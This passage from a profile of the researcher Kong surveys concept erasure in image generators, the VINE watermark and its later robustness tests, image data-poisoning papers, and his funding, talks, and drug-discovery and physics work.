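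Other researchers have avoided the replacement problem in other ways. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) take the embedding of each training prompt and subtract the part that points towards the erased concept. The remainder describes the rest of the scene and serves as the training target.

### More concepts and newer models

Lu and colleagues acknowledged that MACE's harmonic mean fell noticeably as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and that this might prevent the method from erasing thousands of concepts from more advanced models. Part of the difficulty is that MACE needs a separate LoRA for each concept. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept MACE's way of suppressing attention but trained one LoRA for each group of related concepts, such as several species of bird. They compared the two methods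 by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four explicit terms together.

| Measure | MACE | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Erased celebrities still recognised | 6.25% | 7.50% |
| Erased objects still recognised | 9.17% | 4.17% |
| Exposed body parts detected | 158 | 121 |
| Retained celebrities recognised | 78.50% | 83.38% |
| Retained objects recognised | 50.63% | 65.00% |
| Storage | 198 MB | 154 MB |

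MACE still erased well in this test, but the classifier recognised only about half of the objects that MACE was supposed to leave alone. Tu and colleagues also report that the image generator could no longer produce a coherent person or bird after MACE erased 30 examples of either. The scores they give for how well such pictures matched the prompt differ much less than this failure suggests, with MACE at 25.5 and their own method at 26.1.

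By 2026 other groups had gone well beyond 100 concepts. The method in *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng and colleagues, 2026) could erase up to five times as many concepts as the best competing method before picture quality became unacceptable. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* that earlier methods could erase at most a few hundred, and they designed theirs for thousands.

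Erasure techniques designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 do not carry over well to the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, which use a different type of network, a transformer, and a different training method, flow matching. Lu also worked on this problem, as second author of *EraseAnything* (2025). Daiheng Gao led that paper, and Kong was not involved. Like MACE, *EraseAnything* trains LoRAs and suppresses attention to the unwanted concept. It also compares concepts with one another during training to keep unrelated ones intact.

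Version 1.4 nevertheless remained a common test model. The method in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reached the same average erasure score, 96.83%, on versions 1.4 and 3. Such scores measure only the pictures a model produces. Shi, Wei and colleagues audited six methods, including MACE, in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) and found that a concept's absence from those pictures does not show that it is gone from the model.

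## Watermarks, protection of training images and public statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Concept erasure restricts what an image generator can make. Kong has also worked on protecting existing pictures against watermark removal, editing and use as training data.

His first paper on this, in 2023, dealt with visible watermarks, such as the logo a photo agency prints across its previews. Neural networks can remove these in two ways. With an inpainting remover, someone marks the area to be cleaned and the network fills it with plausible content. A blind remover finds the watermark by itself. *Adversarial Attack for Robust Watermark Protection Against Inpainting-based and Blind Watermark Removers*, by Mingzhi Lyu, Yi Huang and Kong, targets both. The code is in DR-NTU (Data), the university's research data archive.

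Huang and Kong had studied adversarial images in 2018 as a threat to iris recognition. Here the same technique protects the owner, who makes small changes to the picture that cause the remover's network to fail. A common weakness of such defences is that the owner has to choose the changes before publishing the picture, so an attacker can wait for a remover that the changes don't affect.

### VINE and the search for a mark that survives editing

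An invisible watermark is a hidden message in an image that a matching decoder can read. In recent systems, one neural network, the encoder, stores a string of bits by slightly changing the pixels, and a second network recovers the bits. Engineers train the two together and damage the image between encoding and decoding, for example with JPEG compression, so that the encoder learns to make marks that survive.

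AI editing does a different kind of damage because the editor redraws the picture, often including parts the user didn't ask it to change. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced W-Bench, a benchmark for measuring this damage, and VINE, a watermark designed to withstand it. Kong was the senior NTU author, and the ICLR conference selected the paper as a spotlight in 2025.

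Including AI editors in the training could address this problem, but training has to trace each error back through all of an editor's steps, which can use up the computer's memory. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a kind of damage that has the same effect but needs less memory.

They started from the fact that any picture is a sum of waves. Long waves (low frequencies) carry broad areas of light and colour, and short ones (high frequencies) carry fine detail. They added a ring-shaped pattern to the low, middle or high frequencies of an original picture x<sub>o</sub> to get a marked picture x<sub>w</sub>. They then ran both through the same editor ε and compared the results:

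$$\big|\mathcal F(\epsilon(x_w))-\mathcal F(\epsilon(x_o))\big|$$

Here F is the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different frequencies. Subtracting the edited original removes the changes the editor would have made anyway and leaves what remains of the pattern. Across 1,000 images, editing mostly wiped out the patterns in the middle and high frequencies but left the low-frequency ones largely intact. Pixelation and defocus blur had a similar effect, but JPEG compression did not. Lu and colleagues suspect that image generators learn to get the overall content right and put little weight on fine texture.

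Training with several kinds of blur therefore teaches the encoder to put its message into coarse patterns, which makes the mark more robust but lowers the quality of the picture. To hide the mark better, they built the encoder from SDXL-Turbo, a pretrained generator. It makes an image in a single step, which keeps the computation needed to trace errors back through it manageable. A small added network blends the picture with a 100-bit message, the result enters the generator, and the text prompt stays empty. Extra connections carry detail from the original past the generator's compression stage, which would otherwise lose some of it.

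Training balances the look of the picture against the accuracy of the message:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{image}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{message}}$$

The training that produces VINE-Base at first gives almost all the weight to the message, with α at 10 and each part of the image term weighted at 0.01. Once the decoder reads more than 85% of the bits correctly, α drops to 1.5 and the image weights rise to between 0.5 and 2.

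A second version, VINE-Robust, is trained further with InstructPix2Pix, a real editor that changes pictures according to written instructions, so its results don't come from blur alone. To get around the memory problem, Lu and colleagues traced errors back as if the editor had left the picture unchanged. This shortcut only works late in training, after the network has learned to embed a message.

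### Results on W-Bench

W-Bench compares VINE with eleven earlier watermarks on 10,000 photographs. The decoder receives only the edited picture, as it would in practice. The main measure is TPR at 0.1% FPR, the share of watermarked images detected when at most one unmarked image in a thousand is wrongly flagged. If the decoder produced 100 random bits from an unmarked picture, about 50 would match the message by chance, and 66 or more would match less than once in a thousand tries. Counting correct bits without such a limit can mislead, because the bits that one older method, SSL, decoded from unmarked pictures often matched over 70% of the message.

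The table compares VINE-Robust with two other 100-bit watermarks, StegaStamp and TrustMark. In stochastic regeneration, a diffusion model adds random noise to the picture and then removes it. Global editing can affect the whole picture, while local editing affects only a chosen area.

| Edit | VINE-Robust | StegaStamp | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic regeneration | 99.66% | 91.09% | 9.22% |
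| Global, InstructPix2Pix | 97.46% | 93.72% | 77.72% |
| Global, MagicBrush | 94.58% | 91.18% | 85.90% |
| Global, UltraEdit | 86.86% | 51.24% | 43.48% |
| Local, UltraEdit | 99.96% | 98.84% | 76.62% |
| Local, ControlNet-Inpainting | 93.04% | 99.06% | 59.78% |
| Image-to-video | 36.33% | 30.85% | 39.60% |

VINE-Robust's lead over StegaStamp is small in several rows, but StegaStamp degrades the picture much more. StegaStamp's average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of closeness to the original, is 29.65 decibels, compared with 37.34 for VINE-Robust, so its squared pixel error is roughly six times as large.

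The InstructPix2Pix row is a weak test because VINE-Robust was trained with that editor. The UltraEdit rows are better evidence. Even VINE-Base, which was not trained with any AI editor, reached 80.90% after global editing with UltraEdit.

VINE-Robust did worse than StegaStamp after local editing with ControlNet-Inpainting, and worse than TrustMark when a generator turned the picture into a video, though no method passed 40% on the video test. Lu and colleagues attribute the failure on video to movement of objects and the camera, which changes the layout of the picture. They list this failure as a limitation, along with VINE's larger size and slightly slower speed.

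### Does the pretrained generator make the mark more robust?

Lu and colleagues say that building on a pretrained generator makes the watermark both harder to see and more robust. They tested this by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Version | PSNR, in decibels | Detected after stochastic regeneration | Detected after global UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, no blur | 38.21 | 54.61% | 32.62% |
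| Simple network, blur | 35.85 | 86.85% | 62.14% |
| Simple network, blur and InstructPix2Pix | 31.24 | 98.59% | 84.60% |
| VINE-Robust with random initial weights | 35.18 | 99.67% | 84.66% |
| VINE-Robust | 37.34 | 99.66% | 86.86% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the pretrained weights, which improve image quality by about 2 decibels but add only 2.2 percentage points after UltraEdit and nothing after regeneration. Lu and colleagues say this comparison shows "no change in robustness", which doesn't fit the broader claim in their abstract and conclusion. Most of the robustness comes from training with blur and then with a real editor. A simple network gets nearly all of it, but with much lower image quality.

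The claim could still be right indirectly. A better-hidden mark can be made stronger without becoming more visible than before, and the stronger mark might survive more editing. The table doesn't compare versions at equal image quality, which would be needed to test this.

### Later tests by other researchers

The image editors in W-Bench are already old. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested VINE against FLUX.1 Kontext, a newer editor from the Flux family. They detected the watermark in 23.9% of edited bedroom pictures, 42.2% of church pictures and 65.0% of general photographs. They allowed one false alarm in a hundred, and W-Bench's stricter limit of one in a thousand could only have lowered these figures. After edits with two older editors, DiffusionCLIP and Eff-Diff, they detected the watermark in 83.2% to 100% of pictures.

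The test used only 30 pictures per set, and some of the edits were drastic. The instructions for bedrooms and churches changed the type of scene, for example into a gothic cathedral, so little of the original may have remained to protect. The general photographs had milder edits, such as adding a butterfly, along with changes of style or lighting, but VINE still lost about a third of its watermarks in that set.

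Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the watermarks by retraining VINE's decoder on up to 3,200 edited bedroom pictures. Detection hardly changed, which suggests that the edit had destroyed the message rather than just made it harder to read. Their solution is to retrain the editor to preserve watermarks, which raised detection of VINE to 100% on all three sets. This works only if the company that runs the editor cooperates, so it doesn't stop someone who deliberately uses an editor without this training.

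*RDSplat* (2025), which presents a watermark for 3D scenes, reports that VINE's marks also failed to survive being built into a scene and viewed from new angles. On ordinary views of the scenes, VINE's marks were much less visible and its training against editing helped, but the 3D method did better after regeneration and one kind of local editing.

In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger benchmark of 32 watermarks and 34 attacks and found that only marks built in while a generator makes the picture reliably survive regeneration. They did not test VINE, which adds its mark afterwards, so it is unclear whether its 99.66% would hold up against the FLUX-based regeneration that did the most damage in their tests. Photographers generally still need a mark that is added afterwards, because their pictures come from a camera.

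Kong and Shilin Lu have also worked on hiding information in 3D scenes. According to Lu's publications page, their 2025 preprint with Yan Ren, *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, describes a method for hiding one 3D scene inside another and using a key to control who can recover it. The method can hide several secrets in the same scene. The team also proposed a way to measure whether the hidden content leaves statistical traces in the scene's data, since these can reveal a secret even when the scene looks normal.

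### Poisoned training images

A watermark can help an artist show where a picture came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a model on the picture. Data poisoning can prevent useful training by altering images so that a model trained on them learns badly or learns something else. For example, if every cat picture in a collection carries the same faint pattern, a model may learn to recognise the pattern instead of the cat, and then fail on ordinary pictures of cats. Researchers call this a data availability attack. Artists can use it to make their pictures useless for training, but it can also be used to sabotage a developer's model.

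Nanyang Technological University lists two papers by Huang, Lyu, Jeremy Styborski and Kong at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* is about poisoning images, and *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* is about defending models that learn from images without labels.

These aims conflict because a defence cannot distinguish an artist's changes to an image from a saboteur's. A method that counters the sabotage of a model could therefore also help a company train on images whose owners had tried to protect them.

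### Funding and public statements

Two Singapore government bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, supported the VINE research under the Trust Tech Funding Initiative. The acknowledgement includes the usual disclaimer that the opinions in the paper are the authors' own.

Nanyang Technological University lists a talk by Kong, "Vulnerability, Misuse and Protection of Deep Networks", at three Chinese universities in April 2024 and two more in February 2025. In March 2024 he took part in a deepfake workshop in Riyadh and gave an online talk, "AI: Good, bad and the risk", to a conference in India. In May 2024 he gave another online talk, on risk and safety concerns in deep networks. On 26 January 2026 he took part in AI for Online Safety Day, during a week of AI events that Singapore held alongside the AAAI conference.

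The list gives titles or event names but no abstracts, so it shows which subjects he chose but not what he argued. Neither the list nor his biography contains a statement on AI regulation or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The papers he co-wrote are more explicit. In the VINE paper, Lu and colleagues warn that malicious users can alter an artist's or photographer's work, even if it has a watermark, and make new content without giving credit. The abstract of MACE, their 2024 erasure method, mentions harmful and misleading pictures. These joint statements explain why a technical problem matters, and they concern people misusing AI, not AI systems acting against human wishes.

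### Drug discovery and physics

Besides safety, Kong's biography lists drug discovery, healthcare, physics-informed AI, and biometrics and forensics as current research areas. It also lists Rolls-Royce, Siemens, Procter & Gamble, Hyundai and Nanyang Biologics as industrial partners.

In drug discovery, he has worked on docking, which means predicting how a candidate drug molecule fits into a protein. A 2022 paper with Zechen Wang and others combined a neural network with a conventional formula for scoring the fit. The whole calculation is differentiable, so a computer can calculate which small movements of the molecule would improve its score.

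His physics work includes faster simulation of moving fluids. Conventional programs divide the space around an object into many small cells and calculate the flow through each, which can take a long time. Jessica Loh, Kong and three others used neural networks for such simulations in a paper that the machine-learning conference ICML chose as a spotlight in 2024.

Nanyang Technological University lists 14 conference papers by Kong from 2023 to 2025, five of them about watermarks, concept erasure or data poisoning. This count is only a rough guide to how he divides his time, because the list omits at least one paper, on the erasure method ANT. His talks have moved towards medicine. The three dated talks with titles after February 2025 are about medical images and drug discovery. The latest, in April 2026, was about using AI to predict the biological activity of possible drugs.
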